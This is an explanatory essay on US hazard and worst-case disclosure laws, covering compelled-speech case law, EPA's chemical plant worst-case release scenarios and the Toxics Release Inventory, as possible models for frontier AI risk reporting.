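# Hazard and Worst-Case Disclosure Laws in Regulated Industries as Models for Frontier AI Reporting

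## Hazard disclosure laws and the limits on compelled speech

A hazard disclosure law requires a company to report dangers, releases, injuries or possible accidents from its own activity. The United States has had such laws for decades. Chemical plants estimate how far away their largest single release could cause serious harm and file the estimate with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Factories report the toxic substances they release. Drug makers report illnesses and deaths among people who took their products, and employers keep logs of injuries at work. Companies have rarely gone to court to argue that these duties violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

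Some newer reporting laws have fared worse in court. In 2022 California required large social media companies to report on how they moderate content, and online businesses to report on the risks their services pose to children. Challengers attacked both laws as compelled speech, meaning a statement the government forces someone to make, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the central reporting duty in each. The AI company xAI is fighting a California law that requires summaries of training data. California and New York now also require frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set in law, to report on catastrophic risk.

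The older and newer disclosure laws appear to require much the same thing, an account of the harm a business might do. Either the older laws differ in a way that is constitutionally relevant, or companies never challenged them on constitutional grounds.

### Who gets the report, and what is in it

These duties differ in who receives the report and who, if anyone, publishes it. A company may only have to keep the report on site, where an inspector can ask for it. It may instead have to file the report with an agency, which either keeps it confidential or publishes it. Or the company may have to publish the report itself, usually on its own website. Anything a company sends to a government agency is a regulatory filing, whether or not the agency publishes it.

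Reports also differ in what they contain. The simplest give a count, such as the pounds of a chemical that a factory released in a year. Some describe an event, such as a crash or a patient's death. Others give the result of a calculation by a fixed method, such as a worst-case release scenario. The accident in the scenario has not happened, but EPA fixes the assumptions, so two engineers assessing the same plant should get about the same answer. Still others call for a judgement with no fixed method, in which the company must decide for itself what counts as a serious risk, how likely the risk is, or whether its precautions are good enough.

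Real reports often mix these. A count can also involve a hidden judgement, since someone must first decide what belongs in the category.

### The right not to speak

The constitutional objection to hazard disclosure laws goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). The Robert H. Jackson Center's *"If There Is Any Fixed Star," Jackson on Barnette* recounts that in 1942 West Virginia's Board of Education ordered every public-school pupil to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance, under threat of penalties. The Court struck down the rule because government cannot make people declare beliefs they do not hold. The justices thought that forcing someone to affirm something requires even more urgent grounds than forcing them to keep quiet.

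The right not to speak covers facts as well as beliefs, and businesses have long invoked it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Law of Compelled Speech* (2018), traces it to 1894, when Georgia's supreme court struck down a law that made employers give dismissed workers a letter explaining why. Volokh separates two sorts of compulsion. One changes what a speaker is already saying, as when a law makes a newspaper print a politician's reply. The other makes someone reveal facts separately from anything else they are saying, which Volokh thinks "may well be largely permissible". Even so, the essay lists when the government may compel people to tell it facts at all among the doctrine's open questions, with tax returns and census forms as examples, though nobody expects a court to abolish the tax return.

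A disclosure requirement is somewhat easier for the government to defend if only the government sees the report. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes that public disclosures may chill speech more than disclosures to the government, and cites a 2011 appeals court ruling that upheld certain securities filing requirements under very deferential review. The judges gave weight to the fact that only the agency received the information.

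Keeping reports confidential does not fully protect a disclosure law from a First Amendment challenge. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state information about their donors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court signaled that such laws face exacting scrutiny, which is somewhat milder than strict scrutiny, even if only the government receives the names. The case applies to hazard reports only by analogy, because donor lists involve freedom of association and a factory's emissions figures do not.

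### Three levels of review

Once a judge finds that a law compels speech, the outcome depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

Courts start by applying strict scrutiny to any law that dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it must use a measure that burdens speech less if one would serve the purpose. Few laws survive this review. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to make certain disclosures in their pitches. The Court reasoned that making people say what they would otherwise leave out alters the content of their speech, and that the state could have published the information itself.

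Commercial speech gets gentler treatment. The usual definition is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, and in close cases judges ask whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The ordinary test for it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity during the fuel shortage of 1973, and Teaching American History, in its entry on the case, notes that the ban was still in force three years after the shortage had passed. The utility won, 8–1. Under Central Hudson review the government must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances the interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. (Misleading advertising,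 or advertising for something illegal, gets no protection at all.)

The most lenient test is Zauderer review, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement seeking clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded Zauderer for this omission and for using an illustration and giving legal advice in the advertisement. The Court overturned the parts of the reprimand that restricted speech, which concerned the illustration and the advice. It upheld the part concerning the omission because Ohio was only requiring Zauderer to disclose a little more information.

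The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal". Ohio had required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service, whereas West Virginia had told people what to believe about politics or religion. A rule like Ohio's is valid if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome, and the state need not use the least restrictive method. Justices Brennan and Marshall objected that the majority overstated the difference between compelling speech and prohibiting it, and they would have required the state to meet the Central Hudson standard.

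Judges still disagree about how far Zauderer review extends beyond misleading advertisements. The Congressional Research Service found that most courts that have considered the question apply it to other purposes too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) lists examples that include warnings about cigarettes and sugar, labels showing where meat comes from, and companies' stated reasons for buying back their own shares. Some judges read the case more narrowly, including the judge in xAI's suit, who chose Central Hudson review in March 2026. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that Justice Clarence Thomas has gone further and written that the Court "should reconsider Zauderer".

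This scheme fits hazard disclosure laws awkwardly. Both of the easier tests are for commercial speech, and a technical filing with a regulator doesn't advertise anything or propose a sale. Courts can therefore review a warning on a package leniently, while a report that no customer will ever read could, in principle, face the strictest review.

### What "uncontroversial" came to mean

For three decades, the word "uncontroversial" had little effect on how courts ruled. They generally upheld a disclosure law if the required statement was true. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA.

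The case concerned crisis pregnancy centers, which offer free services to pregnant women and try to dissuade them from abortion. California required licensed centers to give clients a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, along with a telephone number. Nobody disputed that the notice was accurate. The justices held, five to four, that Zauderer review did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". They added that the notice requirement would have failed even intermediate scrutiny, since it did not cover most clinics that serve low-income women and the state could have run its own publicity campaign.

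California also required unlicensed centers to announce that they had no license. The state lost on this requirement too, even though the notice stated a plain fact about the speaker's own business. The majority assumed for argument's sake that Zauderer review applied. Under that standard, California had to prove that the harm was more than hypothetical and that the notice was no broader than reasonably necessary, and the majority found that it had proved neither.

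*The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) concludes that even an indisputable fact can now fall outside the lenient test. The Court's opinion does not settle whether the controversy has to be about the subject in general or the truth of the particular statement, or whether it has to be political. The majority said that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", but did not specify which warnings those were.

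Lower courts have since ruled in different ways. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiofrequency exposure, because the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe later rulings by the same court against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, in which scientific disagreement was enough to make a warning controversial. They suspect that judges are more wary of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of disclosures that explain how it works, though this is not a formal rule. If they are right, hazard disclosure laws are especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because they require companies to describe the harm their products could cause.

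A later case, *Chiles v. Salazar*, makes it harder for a state to defend its reporting duty by arguing that the duty is only a small part of a law about conduct. In that case, which concerned what a Colorado counselor may say to clients, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law regulating the content of speech does not escape searching review just because it mostly governs conduct.

### The two Ninth Circuit rulings of 2024

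Two decisions have since applied strict scrutiny to requirements that companies write reports about their own operations. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day in July 2024. Both rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, so the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned California's social media law, which required companies to report to the state's Attorney General twice a year. Each company had to say whether and how it defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how many posts it had flagged and acted on in each. The trial judge applied Zauderer review, reasoning that a company only had to describe policies it already had. The appeals panel disagreed because the reports were not advertisements, companies had no economic motive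 to write them, and deciding whether posts on election fraud count as misinformation, for example, means giving an opinion on a fraught political subject. The state argued that the law was only a transparency measure, but the panel asked "transparency into what?" and reasoned that if any disclosure about a company's activities counted as commercial speech, the state could demand almost anything under a lenient test.

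California did not argue that the reports could survive strict scrutiny. The injunction covered the statistics as well as the definitions, because the law grouped the statistics by the contested categories. The panel did not rule on the parts of the law that require a company to submit its terms of service and describe how it enforces them, which do not mention particular categories.

In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta challenged California's law on online services likely to be used by children. Before offering a new service of this kind, a business had to assess whether it could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content or contacts, among other risks, and plan how to reduce the dangers it found. The state could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential. The panel rejected California's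 argument that this confidentiality put the reports outside the First Amendment, because businesses were still required to write them. It reasoned that a business could not estimate a child's exposure to harmful material without first forming a view of what material is harmful, and that the duty to reduce the risk made the business a censor for the state.

The Ninth Circuit objected to this risk report because the risk in question was children's exposure to disfavored speech. It did not condemn risk reports in general, and it said that a duty to measure certain other risks from a company's services and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". It also contrasted this report with the "purely factual" disclosures required by a California privacy rule, under which large data businesses disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal information. The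 panel expressly left open whether a narrower report could cover two of the eight factors that businesses had to assess: design features that keep children using a product, and the collection of their sensitive personal information.

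## Chemical plants: worst-case release scenarios

The duty to file worst-case release scenarios comes from section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990 with disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, in mind. The section required EPA to write rules for preventing sudden releases of dangerous chemicals. EPA issued the main rule, known as the Risk Management Program, in 1996 (40 CFR Part 68).

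### Who files a plan and what goes into it

The program covers any site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in one process. About 11,740 sites have current plans on file, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), a rule that expanded the program. Covered sites include oil refineries and large chemical works, but also water treatment plants, food warehouses that use ammonia for refrigeration, and farm supply dealers.

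Each site must assess what a release could do, take steps to prevent one and prepare to respond. It then sends EPA a summary called the risk management plan and resubmits it every five years. The plan contains a worst-case release scenario, an accident history and, for most processes, at least one "alternative" scenario.

For the accident history, which needs no modeling, the company lists releases from the past five years that killed or injured people, did significant damage or forced neighbors to evacuate or stay indoors. The company may ask EPA to keep other parts of the plan confidential as business secrets, but not the accident history. According to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a guide to the program by the environmental law group Earthjustice, companies have reported more than 2,800 incidents since 2004, in which 113 people died. EPA put the damage from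 reported accidents at about $540 million a year between 2016 and 2020.

An alternative scenario is an accident that is more likely than the worst case. It must also be serious enough to cause harm beyond the site boundary, unless no such accident is possible. The company chooses the accident within those limits, so two careful engineers could pick different ones for the same plant and both comply. J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, a compliance publisher's copy of the regulation, lists accidents to consider, such as a transfer hose that splits or a pipe that fails at a weld or valve.

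Operators have much less choice in the worst-case scenario, and EPA uses the resulting distance to help decide how strictly to regulate a plant, as well as to inform people about it. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut the program back, describes three levels of regulation. A process qualifies for the lightest, Program 1, only if no school, hospital or other public place lies within its worst-case distance and it has had no accident with effects outside the site in the past five years. Processes in Programs 2 and 3 need a fuller accident prevention program and an emergency response program.

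### The worst-case calculation

EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) sets out a method simple enough to do with a worksheet. The company assumes that the worst-case release happens and works out how far the harm would spread. It does not have to consider what might cause the release or how probable it is.

1. **Pick the vessel.** The company finds the largest quantity that any single tank or pipe holds. If written procedures keep a tank below its full capacity, the lower figure counts. EPA tells companies not to add up tanks that connect to each other. A smaller tank can still be the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the fence, because the aim is to find the release that reaches furthest.

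2. **Empty it.** For a toxic gas, the company assumes that everything escapes within ten minutes, so the release rate is the quantity divided by ten. For a toxic liquid, it assumes that the whole tank spills at once, spreads into a pool one centimeter deep and evaporates. For a flammable substance, it assumes that the contents form a cloud and explode.

3. **Count passive safeguards only.** A building around the tank may reduce the release rate, and so may a dike, a low wall that keeps a spill from spreading. These work without anyone switching them on. Water sprays and emergency shutoff valves do not count, however reliable they are.

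4. **Set the weather.** The wind blows at 1.5 meters per second, or 3.4 miles per hour, and the air is very stable, a condition meteorologists label class F. SCDHEC's *Offsite Consequences of Accidental Releases*, from South Carolina's environmental agency, describes this as nighttime weather. Gas mixes slowly into such air, so the cloud stays concentrated for longer. A company with its own model may assume milder conditions only if local records show that the wind was always stronger, or the air always less stable, over the previous three years.

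5. **Find the distance.** For each toxic substance, the rule fixes a concentration known as the toxic endpoint. Below it, a short exposure should no longer cause serious injury. The company looks up how far the cloud would travel before thinning to that level. For explosions the endpoint is a blast pressure of one pound per square inch, at which broken windows and falling debris could seriously hurt people.

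A site usually needs one worst-case scenario for all its toxic substances and another for all its flammable ones. It may need more if tanks at opposite ends of the property threaten different neighborhoods. The Code of Federal Regulations lists what the company must then report, including the quantity released, the release rate, the weather, the distance and the public places within that distance.

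### A one-ton cylinder of chlorine

Suppose a water treatment plant keeps two one-ton cylinders of chlorine connected to the same process. In SAFTENG's *EPA Region 1 Letter to Drinking Water and WWTPs regarding Chlorine*, a safety website's copy of a letter to water utilities, EPA gives the threshold for chlorine as 2,500 pounds. One cylinder holds 2,000 pounds and would leave the plant outside the program. Two bring it in. The worst case still involves only one of them, because the rule looks at the largest single vessel:

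2,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 200 pounds per minute

The operator looks up that rate in EPA's table for chlorine, which gives separate distances for rural sites and for urban sites, where buildings and trees break up the cloud. EPA advises wastewater plants to expect a distance of several miles if they have more than the threshold quantity of a toxic gas like chlorine, so these plants are unlikely to qualify for Program 1.

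If the cylinders stand inside a building, the operator may use a lower release rate, which shortens the distance. A gas alarm, a well-trained crew, or the operator's opinion that a cylinder would never empty in ten minutes does not change the distance.

The result depends heavily on the size of the container. A plant that draws its chlorine from a 90-ton rail car would start from a release rate of 18,000 pounds per minute instead of 200, so the rule gives operators a reason to store less in one place. The incentive is imperfect because an operator could replace one large tank with many small cylinders and report a much shorter distance without reducing the total amount of chlorine on the site.

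### How accurate the figure is

EPA's guidance describes its worst-case distances as rough estimates that will usually be too long, because the assumed weather is rare and seldom lasts. They can also be too short, for example when a process runs at very high temperature or pressure. The tables stop at 25 miles, and EPA considers results beyond about six to ten miles very coarse, because there is almost no data from experiments or real accidents to check them against. EPA urges communities not to plan emergency responses around the worst case and recommends using the alternative scenarios instead.

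The method also allows more variation than the fixed assumptions suggest. Engineers who use EPA's tables should get closely matching results, but the tables are optional, and a company may use its own computer model if the model meets certain conditions. EPA acknowledges that results sometimes differ considerably between models. One common program, ALOHA, reports any distance above six miles only as "greater than 6 miles", but EPA's filing system accepts only a number. A company can explain this problem in the plan's executive summary.

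These limits matter when people add up the figures for the whole country. Earthjustice says over 175 million Americans, about half the population, live under the threat of chemical disasters. Such a figure is not an estimate of likely casualties. A count that relies on worst-case distances includes everyone in a full circle around each plant, though a real cloud drifts in one direction, and it includes people whose local plant has never had a serious release.

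### Why EPA fixed the assumptions

The federal government had already tried requiring worst-case analysis without fixed assumptions, and had given up. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under regulations from 1978, an agency that lacked important information about those effects, and could not get it at reasonable cost, had to include a "worst case analysis". The regulations did not specify how bad the worst case should be, so the agency or anyone suing it could always imagine something worse.

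In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for the regulations, withdrew the worst-case analysis requirement because it encouraged endless speculation. Agencies would instead discuss reasonably foreseeable effects, which could include unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed plans for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Ninth Circuit had faulted the Forest Service for not analyzing the worst harm the resort could do to a herd of mule deer. The justices unanimously reversed. They held that the National Environmental Policy Act does not require a worst-case analysis, and they accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's reasons for dropping its own requirement for one.

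EPA's chemical rule is in one way more pessimistic than the regulation the council withdrew, because it doesn't require companies to say how probable the worst case is, as the earlier regulation required of agencies. But EPA limits what a company must model, while AI risk assessments have no such limit. Nobody can insist that a chemical company model a second tank bursting, a slower wind, or a more sensitive population.

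The fixed assumptions also limit what a company has to assert. When it files a worst-case distance, it reports the result of applying a government method to its largest tank. It does not have to agree that the accident could happen or that the plant is dangerous. EPA made the debatable choices when it set the weather and decided what concentration counts as harmful. The California children's law in *NetChoice* left such choices to each business. The alternative scenario falls between the two, because the company chooses which accident to describe but still describes how a chemical behaves.

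### Who may see the worst case

The first plans were due in 1999. That year Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted public access to the scenarios because of fears that terrorists could use them to choose targets. The law limits access to the parts of a plan that describe what a release would do outside the facility, and to any database or national ranking built from them. A company may still publish its own scenario.

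The public can read paper copies of the scenarios in federal reading rooms. A visitor may see scenarios for up to ten plants a year anywhere in the country. They may also see the scenarios for every plant whose worst-case zone reaches the area covered by the emergency planning committee where they live or work. EPA admits that even large states have few reading rooms and that most are not close to the communities at risk.

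For years EPA restricted access to its whole database as a matter of policy, including accident histories and chemical names, which the 1999 law does not cover. People could request this information under the Freedom of Information Act or ask their local emergency planning committee. The committees are an unreliable substitute, since a 2023 survey that EPA cites found 2,554 active ones and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown.

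Two government assessments set out the main arguments against and for publishing the plans, but both were predictions made in 2000, when the program had barely begun. The Department of Justice concluded that criminals would find it useful to have scattered public facts about plants in one place. EPA concluded that publication would probably lead to fewer and less serious accidents, since companies would compare themselves with others and neighbors would ask questions.

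EPA has changed its position several times since:

- **2017.** A week before the Obama administration ended, EPA required companies to give certain hazard information to any member of the public within 45 days of a request. It also required a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.
- **2019.** The first Trump administration repealed the duty to answer requests, on the ground that the earlier rule had given too little weight to security. It kept the public meetings. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's history of the changes, notes that the repeal came before the main 2017 requirements had taken effect.
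- **2024.** The Biden administration restored the duty in a narrower form. Only people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant may ask. EPA chose that distance because 90 percent of toxic worst-case distances are six miles or less.
- **2026.** On February 24 the second Trump administration proposed to repeal the duty again and have EPA publish some of the information itself.

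Under the 2024 rule, a company must provide on request the names of its regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, its accident history and details of its emergency arrangements. It must also disclose certain safety recommendations that it declined to follow, and its reasons. It must announce publicly, for example on a website or social media, that people can request this information, and offer translations into at least two languages other than English spoken in the area. The rule does not require it to release the worst-case scenario. Companies have until May 10, 2027 to comply.

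When EPA finished the 2024 rule, it launched the Public Data Tool, a website with a map and most of the information that the 1999 law leaves unrestricted. EPA later took the tool offline. The 2026 proposal would write a reduced version into the regulation, with no map and with searches only by county or facility name. EPA also asked for comments on keeping the tool offline permanently.

The evidence that publication endangers plants is weak. A 2021 study that EPA cites found 84 deliberate attacks or other intentional incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. The underlying data contained no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s, though EPA added that existing safeguards might explain the absence. In 2026, under an administration more sympathetic to the security objection, EPA still knew of no new data linking the release of plan information to crime. It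 also observed that its Toxics Release Inventory puts facility and chemical information online without added security risk.

Evidence of the benefits is not much stronger. EPA cites reviews from 2020 and 2025 which found that people who receive information before an emergency know more and are readier to act. That is a good reason to tell neighbors what to do if a siren sounds, but it is not evidence for EPA's prediction in 2000 that plants would have fewer accidents if their neighbors could read about them.

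The 2026 proposal has not yet become law. Comments closed on May 11, but the program's main web page, EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, still listed it as a proposal in August 2026, and Earthjustice still described it as one on September 24. If EPA adopts it, companies will still file their plans, but the government will do the publishing. The Supreme Court pointed to the same alternative in *Riley* and *NIFLA*, though EPA's stated reasons are cost and security, not speech.

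### The lawsuit over the 2024 rule

Oklahoma, other states and several industry groups challenged the 2024 rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The lead case, *Oklahoma v. EPA*, dates from May 9, 2024. Industry groups also asked EPA to reconsider, and after it refused that December they filed a second suit, *National Association of Chemical Distributors v. EPA*. In March 2025 the new administration asked the court to pause the litigation while it rewrote the rule. According to Beveridge & Diamond, nobody opposed the request, and the court granted it within a week. The court has therefore not ruled on any of the challengers' arguments.

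Disclosure was a small part of the rule's expected cost to companies. EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $256.9 million a year. The public information requirements accounted for $12.8 million of that, or about 5 percent, and a requirement that some plants adopt safer technology accounted for $168.7 million, or roughly two-thirds. A company deciding where to spend its legal budget would naturally start with the safer-technology requirement.

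Industry objected to the disclosure requirements during the public comment period. Commenters argued that the requirements would help terrorists and hackers, expose trade secrets, duplicate the 1986 right-to-know law and cost more than EPA thought. Some called the six-mile limit arbitrary. Others predicted that the information would make communities anxious, and EPA replied that people near the plants were anxious already. Neither EPA's 2024 summary of the comments on disclosure nor its 2026 review of past objections includes a First Amendment argument. These summaries may omit an isolated comment that made one, but it was plainly not a main objection.

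The omission is striking because the 2024 rule gave challengers possible grounds to object to compelled speech. It required companies to speak directly to the public, advertise that they would do so and explain why they had rejected safety advice. EPA also wrote that owners might improve safety "in response to community pressure and oversight". One commenter called that theory misguided because they doubted such pressure would make plants safer, but did not claim a right to stay silent.

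Challengers may now be too late to make the constitutional argument against this rule. Under the Clean Air Act, they can generally raise in court only objections that someone made with reasonable specificity during the comment period. If nobody mentioned the First Amendment in those comments, the judges would probably refuse to consider it even if the case resumed.

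## Factories: the Toxics Release Inventory

Four years before Congress told EPA to write the rules requiring worst-case scenarios, it gave factories a simpler duty. Each year, they must add up the toxic chemicals they have released and send the figures to EPA, which publishes them for each plant in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

### From Bhopal to the 1986 Act

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, put the toll at more than 2,500 deaths and 200,000 injuries. Thousands more died later from their exposure, according to EPA's *More on EPCRA*. In August 1985, a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, released aldicarb oxime, another chemical used to make pesticides, and more than 150 people needed medical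 attention.

Workers and communities in several American states were already demanding information about hazardous materials. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* says that the two accidents strengthened their case, and that environmental groups pressed to know what factories were releasing "beyond the fence line". Congress responded in October 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

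Most of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act deals with emergencies. It provides for local planning committees, through which some people can now see chemical plants' accident plans. It also requires companies to notify officials of sudden releases and tell them which hazardous chemicals are on site. Section 313, which created the inventory, covers routine pollution as well, most of it legal. A neighbor could learn from a section 313 form roughly how much of a chemical a plant keeps, but not whether a tank might fail.

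### What a factory reports

Section 313 (*Toxic chemical release forms* in the U.S. Code) originally applied only to manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees. EPA can add other industries, and has since added metal mines, power plants that burn coal or oil, hazardous waste sites and others. For 2023, 21,669 facilities reported.

A facility must file a form for each listed chemical that it handles above a threshold. For most chemicals, the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year if the facility uses the chemical and 25,000 pounds if it manufactures or processes it. (Congress phased in the second figure, starting at 75,000 pounds.) The thresholds apply to the amount handled, not the amount released, so a factory that uses 12,000 pounds of a solvent must report even if it captures nearly all of it, while one that uses 9,000 pounds and lets it all evaporate need not.

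The form is due every July 1 and covers the previous calendar year. For each chemical, the facility gives:

- what it does with the chemical
- the largest amount on site at any time during the year, as a range
- how it treats or disposes of each stream of waste, and how well the treatment works
- the quantity that went into the air, water and land

The form also covers recycling and any steps the facility took to produce less waste. Facilities with small amounts of waste can often file a shorter form, certifying that the total was below a limit without giving the quantities.

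Facilities do not have to take new measurements. They may use monitoring data they already collect under other laws or, where they have none, submit "reasonable estimates". A senior manager signs the form to certify the reported amounts, but not whether the releases are dangerous or safe. J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions* gives the wording of the certification, which states that the amounts are accurate "based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer".

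The only information a company may withhold as a trade secret is the specific identity of a chemical. It must justify the claim to EPA, give a more general name instead, and still report the number of pounds.

Congress also required EPA to publish the data in a computer database open to anyone, which was unusual in 1986. EPA now posts each year's figures online, first in a preliminary version. In August 2025, for example, it released the 2024 figures as submitted, before it had finished checking their quality. Once a factory has filed its form, it does not have to post anything or answer questions from neighbors, as it would under EPA's 2024 chemical accident rule.

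### The list of chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory list has 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories, according to EPA's *TRI-Listed Chemicals*, which the agency updated in March 2026. Facilities do not currently have to report two of the chemicals, methyl mercaptan and the pesticide ingredient DBNPA, because EPA has stayed their listings.

EPA may add a chemical to the list if there is enough evidence that it causes, or can reasonably be expected to cause, one of three kinds of harm: serious short-term illness at levels likely to occur outside the site, cancer or other lasting damage to health, or significant environmental damage. Anyone may petition EPA to add or remove a chemical.

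Most of the chemicals recently added to the list are PFAS, a large family of synthetic compounds that persist in the environment and build up in the body. In a 2019 defense spending law, Congress added some PFAS directly and provided for others to be added automatically, for instance on the January 1 after EPA finalizes a toxicity value for one. Nine joined the list for 2025, bringing the number of reportable PFAS to 205, according to EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI*. Sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate joined for 2026, with the first reports due in July 2027. Borst (2026), in *EPA adds 'forever chemical' to reporting requirements*, counts it as the 206th.

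The reporting threshold for these PFAS is 100 pounds, compared with the usual 10,000 pounds for a chemical that a facility uses. Facilities must also count these PFAS in mixtures at concentrations they could ordinarily ignore.

EPA added the newest chemical to its regulations without asking for public comments. Congress had left it no discretion, according to EPA's *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2026). A company that objects to an automatic listing therefore has little to gain from suing over the listing rule and would do better to challenge the toxicity figure that triggered the listing. In October 2024, EPA also proposed adding 16 more PFAS and 15 categories covering over 100 others, but it had not finalized the proposal as of February 2026.

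### Did publication make factories cleaner?

Supporters of the inventory thought that publishing emissions data would lead companies to pollute less. In a 1995 memorandum, President Clinton wrote that right-to-know rules give businesses "a strong incentive" to find their own ways of preventing pollution. By 2000, EPA believed there was a broad consensus that publishing the data had led industry to cut its emissions.

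The best-known evidence concerns share prices. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined how journalists and investors reacted when EPA first published the data in June 1989. On the day the figures came out, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, relative to what movements in the wider market would have predicted. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company if its figures were high.

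So investors learned something new from the figures. But a fall in share price does not show that a company polluted less, and a loss of $4.1 million is small for a large chemical company. Share prices may also have fallen because investors expected lawsuits or stricter regulation, in which case the main pressure on companies came from those rather than from disclosure itself. A later study of three highly polluting industries, *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013), found that the market's reaction to emissions data varied by industry.

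EPA put total reported releases for 2023 at 3.3 billion pounds, 21 percent less than ten years earlier. Releases to air fell by 32 percent between 2014 and 2023, but more than half of that drop, 138 million pounds out of 245 million, came from power plants. Only power plants that burn coal or oil have to report, so when a utility replaces a coal plant with a gas one, its releases disappear from the inventory. That part of the decline probably shouldn't be credited to the inventory.

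Changes in coverage can raise the totals. EPA reported that releases rose by 1 percent from 2021 to 2022, mainly because of natural gas processing plants, many of which were reporting for the first time.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the inventory. The first forms covered 1987, so there are no comparable figures from before disclosure. Manufacturers across the country all started reporting at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. During the same years, companies also faced tighter pollution laws and changing technology. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, Bui set out to test the common belief that disclosure had caused the reductions, and noted that existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies.

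Later researchers found better comparisons, such as between places with many newspapers and places with few. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that a plant's emissions get more press coverage when more newspapers are nearby. This supports one step in the theory, since companies can only fear bad publicity if someone will publish it. It also suggests that a government database does less by itself than its supporters hoped.

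EPA's addition of several heavily polluting industries to the inventory allows another comparison. According to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, these industries had to start reporting in 1998, and the public first saw their figures in 2000. The plants were already there, so a change in neighbors' behavior when the data came out would more likely reflect the information than the pollution. In a separate study of house prices, Sanders concluded that the new data led households to revise their beliefs about how polluted their surroundings were. Earlier studies had found that the inventory did not influence households' behavior.

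There is therefore a fairly strong case that people learn something new from publication. Publication plausibly makes factories cleaner too, but the case for that is much weaker than EPA's "consensus" suggests.

### Were the reported drops real?

All of this assumes that the reported figures are right, and companies have a reason to understate them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

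They also ran a test that accountants use to look for fraud. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, the first digit is a 1 about 30 percent of the time and a 9 less than 5 percent of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. Numbers that people invent or guess tend not to follow it. If the monitor readings for a chemical followed a pattern like this, the plants' reports should have too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their air emissions of either chemical.

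More recent findings are more favorable to the inventory. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same kind of test to lead again and found that reporting had become more accurate, a result they called a puzzle. Other researchers have since found the expected pattern in the release and disposal data more broadly, and took this to mean that errors and manipulation are not widespread. But the test can't detect uniform underreporting, because the first digits would still follow Benford's law if every plant reported exactly half of what it released.

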